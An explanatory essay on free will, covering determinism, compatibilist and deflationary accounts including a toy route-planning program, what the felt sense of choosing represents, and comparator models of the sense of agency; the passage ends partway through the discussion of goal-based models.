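# The felt sense of self, the evolution of feeling free, and deflationary accounts of free will

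## Free will, determinism and what a deflationary account says

Free will is the control over choices and actions that a person needs in order to deserve praise or blame for them. This is close to the definition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and most philosophers use something like it, though they disagree about what the control consists of. Some emphasize that a free chooser could have chosen something else. Others emphasize that the choice has to come from the chooser rather than from something that merely acts through them, and many want both conditions.

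Questions about free will arise even in small choices. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, the philosopher Christian List uses the example of having tea one morning instead of coffee. If there was coffee in the cupboard and nobody was insisting on tea, it seems plainly true that List could have had coffee. People rely on truths like this all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) points out that people who deliberate assume that more than one action is open to them, and that people who regret something assume they could have done otherwise.

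Determinism challenges that assumption. It is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including our choices. If it is true, the state of the world a million years ago, together with those laws, already settled that List would have tea. Nobody knows whether it is true. Quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, and physicists have not agreed on one. But we can ask what would follow if determinism were true without settling the physics.

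The best-known answer is the Consequence Argument, which Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen developed in the 1960s and 1970s. On this argument, no one has power over the distant past, the laws of nature, or the fact that the two together entail what happens now, so no one has power over what happens now. The argument depends on the principle that someone with no power over certain facts has no power over their consequences, which is hard to deny in simple cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives the example of a poker player, Diamond Jim, who holds two pairs while an opponent draws a straight flush. Jim has no power over the opponent's cards or the rule that a straight flush beats two pairs, so he has no power over losing the hand.

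Incompatibilism is the view that free will and determinism cannot both be true, and people who accept the Consequence Argument are generally incompatibilists. Some incompatibilists accept libertarianism (unrelated to the political doctrine), the view that people do have free will and so some choices are not determined. Its appeal is that when people choose, more than one option seems open to them, and libertarians think more than one really is. Others accept free will scepticism, the view that people lack the free will needed to deserve blame or praise. One motive for scepticism is a regress argument pressed by Galen Strawson. People choose as they do because of how they are, so to be responsible for a choice they would have to be responsible for how they are. That would require an earlier choice, which would itself depend on how they were then, and so on without end. This argument does not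 rely on determinism, so a sceptic need not be a determinist.

Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true. It is motivated by the thought that coercion, brainwashing and irresistible urges undermine freedom, but causation alone does not. For example, a person who drinks tea because they like it is not acting under anything like a threat.

### What "deflationary" can mean

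On a deflationary account, free will, or the appearance of it, is nothing more than ordinary causal processes of deliberation and control. The term "deflationary" covers several projects that are easy to confuse.

One approach identifies free will with the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. On this view, a causal process can do both, so free will requires nothing beyond such processes. Most contemporary compatibilists offer something along these lines.

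Another approach is to explain why the question seems so deep, in the hope that it will then stop seeming so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, proposed this in *Dissolving the Question* (2008). His model is the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Two people can agree that the air vibrates and that nobody has an auditory experience, and still feel that something is left to settle. He argues that the brain sorts things using a central category, "sound", and that whether the category applies can still feel undecided after every measurable feature is known. The leftover question is, in his view, a by-product of the sorting. Yudkowsky then asks readers to do the same for free will by describing the mental process that, from the inside, would generate the debate. Arguing that people have or lack free will does not count as an answer.

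Finally, free will scepticism denies that people have free will, as when a popular science book claims that free will is an illusion. Scepticism differs from the other projects more than the shared label suggests. Those who identify free will with capacities usually conclude that people have it. And even if a good argument refuted free will, people would still feel free, and what goes on in their heads when they do would still need explaining. From here on, "deflationary account" refers to accounts that identify free will with capacities or explain why the question seems deep, and "scepticism" refers to the denial of free will.

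### A program that could have chosen otherwise

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, builds the explanation around a very simple planning program. A version with numbers shows how it works.

The program has to plan a commuter's route from home to the office, given that it is raining and the trams are not running. It begins by treating every action it can output as available, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through. It then works out where each action leads. If taking the bus leads to the city centre, and the office is a short walk from there, the program records the office as reachable by bus. It also finds a path by bicycle but none by tram, so it drops the tram.

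Next it compares the routes it has kept by calculating what would follow if it output each one. Suppose a route starts with 100 points and loses one for each minute of travel, five for each pound of fare, and 25 for cycling in the rain. The bus takes 40 minutes and costs £2, which leaves 50 points. The bicycle takes 30 minutes and costs nothing, but it is raining, which leaves 45 points. The program outputs "bus".

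Every step is deterministic, so the program will output "bus" every time it is restarted with the same data. Yet there is a legitimate sense in which it could have chosen the bicycle. The bicycle was on the list, with a known path to the goal. If the program had output "bicycle", the commuter would have reached the office, wet, in half an hour. If the morning had been dry, the same program would have scored the bicycle at 70 and chosen it. None of this holds for the tram. On this run the program had no chance of choosing either the bicycle or the tram, but "it could have chosen the bicycle" is still true and "it could have chosen the tram" is false, so "could" marks a real difference between the two options inside the program.

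The program also has to make the comparison even though its answer is already fixed, because the comparison is how the answer gets fixed. Until the scoring is finished, nothing in the program records which option it will output, so it has to process several possible outputs to arrive at the one it was always going to give.

This is also why the decision is a cause of what happens. Without the penalty for rain, the commuter would arrive by bicycle, and without the scoring step, the program would produce no route. A second program could run the same sums but always print "bus" on its last line. Its sums would have no effect on the result, so its deliberation could fairly be called a sham. Both programs are deterministic, so determinism alone cannot be what makes deliberation ineffective.

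People nonetheless tend to take determinism to mean that their deliberation makes no difference. In *Thou Art Physics* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that they picture "me" and "physics" as competing causes of the future, so that if physics determines something, I don't. The remedy is to see "me" as part of physics. Similarly, a hand is made of fingers, a thumb and a palm, so when it picks up a cup, it would be odd to ask whether the hand did it or only those parts.

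Some experiments fit this diagnosis. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues gave people stories about agents whose decisions were completely caused. A strong majority judged the agents free and responsible when the stories described the causes as mental states, but fewer than 20% did when the stories described them as neural events. Nahmias argues that people mistakenly read the neural story as one in which beliefs and desires have no effect, a mistake he calls "bypassing." But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes a serious rival reading. David Rose and Shaun Nichols found that the data better fit the reverse order, in which people first decide that the agent isn't free and then conclude that the agent's mental states did nothing.

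Michael Slote uses the same idea against the Consequence Argument. He argues that people call a fact unavoidable when it has nothing to do with their agency, as with Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon. The distant past is unavoidable in this sense, but a choice that results from the chooser's own deliberation is not, even if the past entails it. Slote concludes that the unavoidability of the past does not carry over to the choice. Steward's *Determinism and Inevitability* (2006) examines a related claim from Daniel Dennett's *Freedom Evolves*, that a deterministic universe need not be one where everything is inevitable.

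Yudkowsky goes further and holds that control requires determinism, or at least patches of it, since nobody could plan or act in a world without lawful order. This is a sound argument that control is impossible in a chaotic world. It is weaker against libertarians, many of whom think that a person's reasons can cause a choice without guaranteeing it, because people could still plan in a world where causes are reliable but not certain.

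Yudkowsky proposes that human brains run a search of this kind by instinct, and that we experience its internal labels without recognizing them as labels. For example, "reachable" feels like *I can get there*. The candidate futures feel like possibilities out in the world, much as uncertainty about a coin that has already landed feels like randomness in the coin. So when people learn that determinism allows only one future, they take this to mean that every action but one is impossible, which conflicts with the options they seem to have. English adds to the confusion by using "could" for two ideas. "I could have a heart attack at any time" expresses a probability, while "I could eat that banana at any time" means that I would eat it if I wanted to.

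Nobody has shown that human choice runs on this algorithm, but the general idea has some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* describes a broad family of models in computational cognitive science in which the mind continually calculates the expected value of the available options, even for behaviour that feels automatic.

### The complaint that this changes the subject

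Incompatibilists reply that this doesn't answer their question. They wanted to know whether the tea drinker could have had coffee with everything up to that moment held fixed, including the tea drinker's brain. For the program, the answer is no. What it would have done on a dry morning is irrelevant to their question because the circumstances would have been different. List, who thinks that free will is real, has a similar worry about compatibilists who reinterpret "could have done otherwise" in this way. List doubts that the weakened notion can support people's understanding of themselves as responsible agents with more than one option really open to them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, poke, compared the reinterpretation to saying that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit if it wanted to, which only means that Mars could be elsewhere if Mars were different.

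The Mars comparison is incomplete because no part of Mars represents the other positions, compares them and moves the planet to the best one. The commuter's program does this with its routes and chooses the bus as a result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes Luke, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he cannot even choose to go outside. It may still be true that he would go outside if he chose to, since he could make that choice only if his phobia had lifted. On the simple conditional reading that Hobbes and Hume favoured, "Luke could go outside" means only "Luke would go outside if he chose to", so it comes out true when it should be false. Philosophers widely regard this kind of example as fatal to that reading.

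Yudkowsky's account seems vulnerable to it. *Possibility and Could-ness* gives the example of a man who could jump off a cliff, in the sense that jumping is among his available actions, although his decision process ensures that he never will. Luke is in the same situation. The account needs a way to distinguish the sane man on the cliff from the agoraphobic at the door, and labelling their actions "reachable" doesn't provide one.

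The most detailed compatibilist attempt to supply the difference is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of reasons-responsiveness. The theory concerns the process that actually produced the action, which they call the mechanism. The mechanism must be receptive to reasons, meaning that the agent can recognise and understand them, including moral ones. It must also be at least weakly reactive to them: in some possible situation with the same laws of nature and the same mechanism, the agent has sufficient reason to do something else, and the mechanism produces that other action because of that reason. The man on the cliff passes this test because he would jump if there were a fire at his back and deep water below. Luke fails it because no reason would get him through the door while his phobia is active. The commuter's program is reactive, since dry weather changes its output,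 but it has no grasp of moral reasons and nobody would blame it for anything.

Fischer and Ravizza attach responsiveness to the mechanism that produces an action, though it would be simpler to attach it to the person. Their reason is a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In one version, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo and would happily switch to electric guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked. Unknown to Zappa, a benevolent demon, Jerry Garcia, will make him play the banjo if he shows any sign of stopping. He shows none, and Garcia does nothing. Zappa could not have done otherwise, yet he seems to play freely, because the process that actually moved him would have led him to switch at Hendrix's request if Garcia had not been there. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that the freedom needed for responsibility depends on how the action came about. They can therefore grant the incompatibilist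 that determinism rules out doing otherwise with everything held fixed, but deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise in that sense.

Whether a given person meets the condition is partly an empirical question. The evidence contradicts philosophers' long-standing use of addiction as the standard example of desires that nobody could resist. People with addictions hold off when a police officer is standing next to them, many turn down drugs for modest payments, and many stay sober for days or weeks at a time. But they also relapse repeatedly after great efforts to stop, which is hard to reconcile with unimpaired control. Responsiveness seems to come in degrees, and researchers disagree about how much of it addiction removes.

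A stronger objection concerns the mechanism's origin. Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who builds a zygote in a deterministic world so that it will grow into a man named Ernie who, thirty years later, murders someone exactly as she planned. Ernie's deliberation is as responsive to reasons as anyone's, yet many people judge that he isn't responsible. The compatibilist must either find a relevant difference between Ernie and an ordinary determined person or accept that Ernie is to blame, and neither option is comfortable.

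So the complaint is right that the program's "could" is not the one in the Consequence Argument. That doesn't mean the program has changed the subject, because the dispute is partly about what the subject was. In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, Knowles describes a defence of compatibilism in which determinism rules out one kind of possibility but free will needs another, and adds that people often confuse this defence with the conditional readings that Luke refutes. The outcome matters less for explaining why the question seems deep. Even if people who call themselves free do mean that they could have acted otherwise with everything held fixed, the planning story might still explain how they came to think so.

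### Four things to keep apart, and two kinds of explanation

The phrase "the sense of free will" covers several states, and findings about one often don't apply to the others. The feeling of freedom is the experience, while choosing, that several options are open and that the outcome is up to oneself. It comes before acting, as when someone stands at a cupboard deciding what to take. The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's own actions and their effects. It accompanies actions such as lifting a kettle, and it can be present when people aren't weighing options, as when they sign their names out of habit. The felt self is the apparent single "I" that chooses and acts. Yudkowsky treats the question of why there seems to be a chooser over and above any particular desire or reason as a separate puzzle.

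Belief in free will, by contrast, is the explicit opinion that people choose freely, which psychologists measure with questionnaires. A convinced sceptic will score low but may feel exactly as free as before when choosing between tea and coffee. So an experiment that lowers people's scores doesn't necessarily change the feeling, and we learn little about people's opinions on determinism from an experiment on whether they feel they moved a pointer.

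Evolutionary explanations of why humans have any of these states come in two main forms. The state may be an adaptation, which spread because it helped its bearers reproduce, or a by-product of another trait that spread for that reason. The heart's pumping, for example, is an adaptation, and the thumping noise it makes is a by-product. The feeling of freedom might be either. Perhaps feeling free helped people reproduce, or perhaps planning did, and the feeling is simply what planning is like for the planner.

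Why the feeling of free will evolved is a separate question from which brain processes produce it today. Yudkowsky harshly criticizes writers who confuse the two. *Dissolving the Question* gives the example of a story in which hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more optimistic and so left more descendants. Even if the story were true, it would not explain the supposed illusion psychologically, because it doesn't describe how a brain generates it.

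The warning is fair against anyone who offers an evolutionary story in place of a mechanism. It does not rule out asking the evolutionary question, since a complete account of how the lens of the eye focuses light would not explain why eyes spread. But it does suggest identifying the mechanism first. If the feeling of freedom is just the planner's "reachable" label as it appears from the inside, then whatever favoured planning also explains the feeling, and no separate benefit is needed. If the brain produces the feeling by some further process, the evolution of that process needs its own explanation. The mechanism also matters for debunking arguments, which hold that a belief is unjustified because what causes people to hold it is not sensitive to whether it is true.

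## What the feeling of freedom represents

When a waiter offers you chocolate or vanilla ice cream and you hesitate, it feels as if you could take either one. Deery (2014), in *Is agentive experience compatible with determinism?*, uses this example to ask whether such a feeling could be accurate if determinism is true. That depends on what the feeling represents, that is, what would have to be true for it to be accurate. Seeing a red apple, for example, represents the apple as red, so the experience is accurate only if the apple is red. It is harder to say what would make the feeling about the ice cream accurate.

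If the feeling of freedom is accurate only when a choice is undetermined, and a deflationary account is right that choices are ordinary causal processes, then the feeling may well be an illusion. Deery and Nahmias (2023), in *The Experience of Free Agency*, think this question is in some ways more important than whether people are morally responsible. Most philosophers agree that people can be responsible in several senses even if determinism is true, and mainly dispute the sense that would justify retribution. An illusion about choosing, however, would affect almost every moment of people's waking lives.

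### Three readings

On the libertarian reading, the feeling of freedom represents the choice as undetermined. John Searle writes that people sense they could be doing something else "all other conditions remaining the same". Timothy O'Connor reports that he seems to produce his decisions himself in view of his reasons, and that the reasons don't seem to cause them. Some compatibilists also accept this description. Hume thought that people have such an experience and that it is false.

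On the compatibilist reading, the feeling of freedom represents something people can have even if determinism is true. John Stuart Mill asked in what sense he was conscious that he could have committed a murder he had decided against. He answered that he could have done it only if he had wanted to more than he was horrified by it. Mill thought that whenever people imagine having acted otherwise, they imagine some earlier difference in what they knew or wanted. In Tomis Kapitan's version of this reading, options feel open because nothing the chooser knows has ruled them out.

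Terry Horgan, a prominent recent defender of a compatibilist reading, thinks the feeling represents what a creature can bring about by moving its body, as opposed to what it can't affect. As Deery explains, Horgan believes many animals have the feeling, and argues that it would be no more useful to them if its accuracy also required indeterminism. This argument is weak, because useful experiences can misrepresent. Colour vision is useful, but many philosophers think it presents redness as a simple quality spread over an apple's surface, and that no such quality exists.

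On the neutral reading, the feeling of freedom represents nothing about determinism. In *Libertarianism and Agentive Experience*, Capes quotes two philosophers who doubt that it could. Richard Holton has "no idea" how being undetermined could be the content of an experience. Tim Bayne thinks experience can no more represent that determinism is false than it can represent the date the Taj Mahal was completed.

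Even on the neutral reading, the feeling could be inaccurate. Bayne points out that an apple must have a certain genetic structure, which nobody can see. If someone sees a wax fruit as an apple, the experience is inaccurate even though it doesn't represent genes. Similarly, the feeling might represent a choice as free without representing what freedom requires. If freedom requires indeterminism, the feeling would then be inaccurate in a deterministic world.

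### What people report

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own experience to decide what the feeling of freedom represents. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, instead surveyed 96 undergraduates who hadn't yet studied free will. The students imagined or remembered a difficult decision after which they thought "I could have chosen otherwise", and picked the statement that best captured what they meant. Among them, 62% said they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. Another 35% said they could have chosen otherwise with everything exactly the same, and 3% chose neither.

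The researchers also asked twelve people to think aloud while choosing between three apartments. They said things like "that's too far", and nobody mentioned a self that settles an otherwise undetermined choice. This is only weak evidence against the libertarian reading, since people rarely mention what they take for granted.

In *Phenomenal Abilities*, Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013) objected that the survey asked about past decisions, by which time the feeling may have faded, and about tough decisions, which invite a different use of "could". When Martin Luther supposedly said "I can do no other", he was expressing his commitment, and he might still have felt that it was up to him whether to recant. It was also unclear whether the students understood the statements they were choosing between.

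Their own three online studies used simpler choices and taught participants what determinism is. In the first, people imagined sledding towards a fork in a path and rated from 1 to 7 whether it felt as if they could go either way. Those who answered 5 or more then learned about determinism, which the researchers called "causal completeness". They read, for example, that if we could replay the past up to Barack Obama's choice of Joe Biden as running mate, including everything in Obama's mind, Obama would choose Biden again. The researchers tested their understanding, corrected mistakes and excluded anyone who made the same kind of mistake twice. The 27 remaining participants rated whether, if causal completeness is true, there was "something mistaken about how that decision felt". Their average rating was 4.93, where 4 is neutral.

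Later groups gave stronger answers. People choosing which of two tree charities should get 50 cents averaged 5.60 when the choice was imaginary and 5.78 when it was real. The average was 5.85 when the real choice was between a charity for trees and one for children with cancer. In the last study, people chose between two buttons, one of which paid a five-cent bonus, and averaged 5.34.

The first group rated whether the feeling would be mistaken, but the later groups rated whether, if causal completeness is true, "I couldn't really have chosen differently than I did". They had just read that under causal completeness Obama's choice "had to happen", so it isn't surprising that they agreed. Someone who had only the kind of feeling Mill described could also agree, since the statement is about what determinism rules out. Deery and colleagues reply that they reminded people of the feeling first,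 and that the sledding question avoids the problem. The sledding question does avoid it, but the group that answered it was small and had the lowest average of the groups that rated a felt ability.

The researchers also tried to rule out Kapitan's version. They asked a separate group whether causal completeness would mean that they had known in advance which button paid. The average answer was 2.66, so people saw that ignorance is consistent with determinism. But Honma and Inarimori (2025) point out in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* that Kapitan's idea is that choosers don't yet know which option they will choose, which is different from not knowing which option pays.

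### Do people mistake determinism for something else?

Participants might also confuse determinism with bypassing, the idea that beliefs and desires have no effect on what people do. Anyone who did would report that determinism conflicts with how choosing feels, whatever that feeling represents.

Deery and colleagues designed the training partly with this in mind. One question asked whether, under causal completeness, Mount St Helens would have erupted even without the earthquake that caused it. About 21% of participants wrongly said yes, but fewer than 3% repeated the mistake after an explanation and a second question. In two of the seven groups, people who had needed correction reported less conflict than those who hadn't. We would expect the opposite if misunderstanding were producing the conflict.

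However, a volcano has no beliefs to bypass, so people could answer this question correctly and still think that determinism makes their own deliberation pointless. Honma and Inarimori describe a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues tested people who had passed a comprehension check. About 95% agreed with at least one of four statements that expressed bypassing. In a separate group, about two-thirds agreed with at least one statement that brought indeterminism into a deterministic story. These figures probably overstate the confusion, because agreeing with one statement out of four was enough to count. The two mistakes also have opposite effects, because people who think a deterministic world leaves several futures open will see no conflict with the feeling of freedom. The 2013 averages could therefore be too high or too low.

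Honma and Inarimori suggest that the experience of deliberating may vary between people, and between one person's choices, which could also explain why the survey results conflict. In that case, the 35% and the 62% of respondents in the 2004 survey might both have described their experience correctly.

### How a feeling could seem libertarian without being so

Horgan admits that he is tempted by the libertarian reading, and tries to explain the temptation away. He distinguishes between an experience that doesn't present a choice as determined and an experience that presents it as not determined, just as failing to hear a clock tick is different from hearing that it has stopped. Horgan thinks introspection shows only that the causes of our choices don't appear in the experience, and that people wrongly conclude from this that the choices appear uncaused.

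Second, Horgan argues that asking about determinism changes the standards for applying the word "free". What someone "can" do depends on which facts we hold fixed. David Lewis noted that he could speak Finnish in a sense that an ape couldn't, but that in another sense he couldn't, because he had never learned it. When people distinguish an ordinary choice from one made at gunpoint, they hold only a few facts fixed. Horgan thinks that a question about determinism leads them to hold everything fixed, so that no determined choice counts as free, and that they don't notice the change.

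This may be part of what happened in the 2013 studies, where the training on determinism came just before the crucial question. But Deery raises a good objection from Shaun Nichols. The experience of a headache doesn't present its causes either, yet people don't conclude that headaches are undetermined. So Horgan needs to explain why people make this mistake about choices in particular.

Deery and Nahmias describe an account, developed by Deery, of what the feeling of freedom represents. Suppose your phone rings on your day off and it's a colleague who probably needs help. You can accept the call, or decline it and play football with your children. To decide, you use a causal model to work out what would follow from each option. The model treats your choice as a variable that you can set to either value, and leaves out whatever would cause you to set it one way. Causal models generally work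 like this, because you find out what a variable affects by varying it and ignoring what normally controls it.

If someone then asks you about determinism, you have to build a larger model that includes the causes of your choice, such as your worries about work and your promise to the children. In this model the choice can take only one value. The choice is open in the smaller model because that model leaves the causes out, so the two models don't really contradict each other. The philosopher Jenann Ismael compares them to views of a building from close up and from far away.

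This account deals with the headache, because you don't plan by treating your headache as something you can set, so it never appears in the model as a variable without causes. The account also fits the planning program in the previous section, which had to consider the bicycle even though it was always going to output "bus". The evidence for the account is indirect. There is good evidence that people use causal models, but the surveys don't test whether those models produce the feeling of openness.

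### The libertarian argument from experience

Some libertarians think that the feeling is evidence for their view. Capes sets out a version of the argument that Deery attributes to O'Connor and others:

1. Our experience of freedom is accurate, unless we have good reason to think otherwise.
2. The experience has libertarian content: it represents us as able to do otherwise with the past and the laws of nature held fixed.
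3. If the experience has libertarian content, it is accurate only if libertarianism is true.
4. So libertarianism is true, unless we have good reason to think otherwise.

Under the presumption of accuracy, we trust the feeling of freedom as we trust sight. Carl Hempel objected that a man who gives a speech because a hypnotist told him to may feel completely free. But sight sometimes misleads people too, and we still rely on it. The man should discount his feeling if he knows about the hypnosis, but most of us have no comparable reason to discount ours.

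Derk Pereboom raises a more serious objection, which goes back to Spinoza. Decisions have neural or subconscious causes that people don't notice, and people would feel just as free if those causes determined every decision. Capes replies that the mere possibility of error doesn't discredit an experience, and that nobody has compelling evidence that hidden causes do determine our decisions.

Capes also considers an objection, adapted from van Inwagen, that the feeling of freedom seems to be no evidence of free will because it is no evidence that Martians haven't secretly fitted people with devices that determine every decision. Capes answers that looking like a zebra is evidence that an animal is a zebra, even though it isn't evidence that the animal isn't a cleverly painted mule. The zebra example is plausible because we know that painted mules are rare, but nobody knows that hidden causes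 rarely determine decisions. Capes uses these replies to defend only the claim that the feeling is some evidence of free will, whatever free will turns out to require. They would give much less support to the claim that choices are undetermined.

Holton and Bayne doubt that any experience could represent indeterminism, which challenges the claim about libertarian content. The best answer is Andrew Sims's argument that people often experience more than one future as physically possible. If determinism is true, only one future is physically possible, so the experience would be inaccurate even though it doesn't represent determinism as such. This shows that libertarian content is possible, but the surveys did not settle whether people's experience has it.

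Capes rejects the inference from libertarian content to libertarianism, because libertarianism includes the claim that free will requires indeterminism. Even an accurate experience of an undetermined choice would not show that free choices have to be undetermined, just as seeing a red sports car doesn't show that sports cars have to be red. Many compatibilists think free will is compatible with both determinism and indeterminism, so they could accept everything the experience represents. It is also hard to see how anyone could experience such a requirement.

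Libertarians could reply that free will requires indeterminism because of what "free" means. Deery and Nahmias assume that people get the concept of free will partly from the experience of choosing. If "free" just means having what we seem to have when we choose, and we seem to have options that are open with everything held fixed, then free will requires indeterminism by definition. This is probably the libertarian's best reply, but it works only if the concept includes everything in the experience. The concept of red apparently doesn't include everything in the experience of red, since people learn it from experiences in which red seems to be a simple surface quality, and most still call apples red after learning some physics. A libertarian could instead use the Consequence Argument to establish that free will requires indeterminism, but then the feeling would show at most that the requirement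 is met.

Kissel, who isn't a libertarian, thinks in *On Libertarianism as an Explanatory Hypothesis* (2019) that critics have underrated a different version of the argument. Kissel lists ten ways in which people seem to be free, including seeming to be the source of a choice, to control it and to have several courses of action available. Agent-causal libertarianism, on which the person causes the choice and no prior event determines it, would explain all ten by saying that people have these powers and can perceive that they do. Horgan's and Holton's explanations cover only one or two items on the list.

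The complaint about the rival explanations is fair. But Kissel's preferred explanation requires people to perceive how their choices come about, and the scientific models Kissel cites for it are about the sense of agency. Sensing that your hand moved as you intended is very different from sensing that nothing determined your decision to move it.

### Torn and effortless choices

An account of the feeling should also explain why some choices feel more open than others. A diner who likes two flavours equally may be torn between them, while other choices are effortless, such as Capes's example of grabbing a toddler who is about to run in front of a bus.

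Mill's version of the compatibilist reading has trouble with both cases. The torn diner feels able to take vanilla as things are, without first wanting it more. The parent had the conditional ability to stand still, since they would have done so if they had chosen to, but Capes reports that letting the child go didn't feel like an option. If the feeling represented conditional abilities, the parent should have felt able to stand still. Horgan thinks that even a mother who leaps into a river to save her drowning child has a basic sense of having options, with a sense of urgency added to it. Capes doesn't find this in his own experience.

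The causal-model account does better, because the diner's model has two values for the choice, while the parent never considered a second one. The libertarian reading can also handle both cases, since two futures may seem possible to the diner and only one to the parent. The neutral reading can too, if the feeling represents which options are available but not what makes them available.

Libertarians such as Robert Kane think that free will depends on torn choices, but people don't feel freest when making them, which might seem to count against the libertarian reading. Nahmias and colleagues describe a 1927 study in which Honoria Wells and five other trained observers chose between pairs of drinks over hundreds of trials. When the choice was close, they tended to report discomfort and less control, including "a great feeling of impotence". In surveys Malcolm Westcott published in 1988, people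 rated how free they felt in seven kinds of situation, and they gave the lowest rating to deciding between two important and apparently equal options.

But someone torn between options may feel strongly that several are open and only weakly that the outcome is up to them. Wells's observers complained about a lack of control, which doesn't suggest that the options felt closed. In the 2013 charity study, 39 of 42 people felt able to choose either of two similar tree charities. When the choice was between trees and children with cancer, 43 of 50 felt able to choose either, although 90% of the 40 among them who passed the training chose the children. A clear preference did little to stop people from feeling that they could have chosen the other option.

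### Reconciling the feeling with a deflationary account

If the compatibilist reading is correct, a deflationary account has no illusion to explain, because someone who deliberates and acts on the result has all the freedom that the feeling represents. The account only has to explain why many people think the feeling conflicts with determinism, as Horgan and Deery try to do.

If the libertarian reading is correct and choices are determined, the feeling of freedom is wrong about them. Deery argues that it could still be accurate in another respect. A person might lie awake at night wondering whether to turn on the light, and might have the same experience when a drug has paralysed them without their knowledge. The feeling is surely more wrong when the person is paralysed, but if both choices are determined, the libertarian reading makes it inaccurate in both cases.

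Deery's solution borrows from David Chalmers's theory of colour. Chalmers thinks that a perfectly accurate experience of red would require a simple quality that nothing has. He also describes an ordinary standard of accuracy, which an experience of a red apple meets if the apple has whatever property normally causes such experiences. Similarly, the feeling of freedom would be accurate by the ordinary standard if the chooser had whatever capacities normally underlie it. The paralysed person lacks them. In *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, Horgan and Timmons (2022) ask whether freedom resembles colour in a related way, in that experience presents a quality that nothing has, yet everyday judgements that seem to attribute it are often true. Deery's proposal preserves the difference between the two nights, but a deflationary account that adopts it has to admit that choices are not fully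 as they seem.

On the neutral reading, whether the feeling is accurate depends on what free will requires. If responsiveness to reasons is enough, the feeling is accurate whenever the person who has it is responsive to reasons. If the Consequence Argument is sound and determinism is true, the feeling is inaccurate, and introspection would not reveal the mistake.

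## How the brain produces the sense of agency

When you reach for the chocolate ice cream you chose, you normally have a sense of agency over what your hand does. The sense of agency is easier to study in a laboratory than the feeling of freedom, because researchers can tamper with an action and ask people whether it still felt like their own. If a deflationary account is right, they should be able to explain people's answers without positing an extra chooser.

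### Comparing feedback with a prediction

The best-known explanation is the comparator model, which began as a theory of how the brain controls movement. Chris Frith applied it to schizophrenia, in which some patients feel that an outside force is moving their limbs or putting thoughts into their minds. Lukitsch (2025) explains in *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* that Frith traced both symptoms to one faulty mechanism, but that most researchers now apply the model only to bodily action. One reason is that predicting a thought arguably means already thinking it.

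Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, illustrate the model with someone turning on a light:

1. You want the light to be on.
2. Your brain works out a motor command that should achieve this, such as pressing the switch.
3. The command goes to your muscles. A copy of it, called the efference copy, goes to a "forward model", which predicts what you will see and feel as a result.
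4. Your hand moves, and your senses register what actually happens.
5. The comparator checks this feedback against the prediction. If they match, you feel that you turned on the light. If the light stays off or comes on in an unexpected colour, the feeling weakens.

The brain can also use this prediction to correct a movement that is about to go wrong, because the prediction is ready before any feedback arrives. On this model, the sense of agency relies on a mechanism that people need anyway to control their bodies.

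The model also explains why the sense of agency is faint. In *The psychology of volition* (2013), Frith suggests that people hardly notice the sensations their own movements cause because the brain has already predicted them. This is why people can't tickle themselves, although a small distortion of the touch brings the tickle back. People notice their agency mostly when it fails, as when they push a door and find it locked.

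Experiments support the model's central claim. In *From action intentions to action effects* (2014), Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard describe studies in which people moved a joystick while watching a virtual hand. When the virtual hand moved differently from their own, they were more likely to attribute its movement to someone else. Delaying the virtual hand's movement had a similar effect.

But the comparator can't be the whole explanation, because what happens before an action also affects the sense of agency. In an experiment by Wenke and colleagues, people pressed a left or right key to match an arrow on a screen. Just beforehand, another arrow flashed too briefly for them to see. Each key press made a coloured patch appear, and people later rated how much control they had over the colours. They felt more control over the colours that appeared after the hidden arrow had pointed the same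 way as their key press, although they had no more actual control over those colours and could predict them no better.

Chambon and colleagues think that the hidden arrow made it easier to select the action, and that people took this ease for control. To test whether people were instead judging their control by how fast they responded, Chambon and Haggard changed the timing so that a matching hidden arrow slowed people down and led to more mistakes. Participants still felt more control after a matching arrow. Ease of selection misled people in these experiments, but outside the laboratory it is usually a good sign of control, since people tend to know what to do in situations they can control.

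### Feeling and judgement

The feeling of agency is the immediate experience that an action is one's own. A judgement of agency is a considered opinion about whether one caused something, and it can draw on anything the person knows. Suppose you press the "close" button in a lift and the doors shut. For a moment it feels as if you closed them. If you know the button is disconnected, you will judge that you didn't close them.

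Most experiments ask people for ratings, which are judgements that people may base on guesswork or on how well they did, as well as on the feeling. Some researchers try to get closer to the feeling with an effect called intentional binding. Frith describes experiments in which people pressed a button, heard a tone a quarter of a second later, and reported when each event seemed to happen. The press seemed later than it was and the tone seemed earlier, so the two seemed closer together. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger move involuntarily, they seemed further apart. But, as Schreiner and colleagues point out, binding often has little relation to people's ratings, and some researchers doubt that it measures agency at all.

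### Comparing feedback with a goal

Schreiner and colleagues propose a simpler model, in which the brain compares feedback directly with the goal. In their model, you feel you turned on the light because you wanted it on and it came on. The model doesn't need an efference copy or a forward model to explain the sense of agency.

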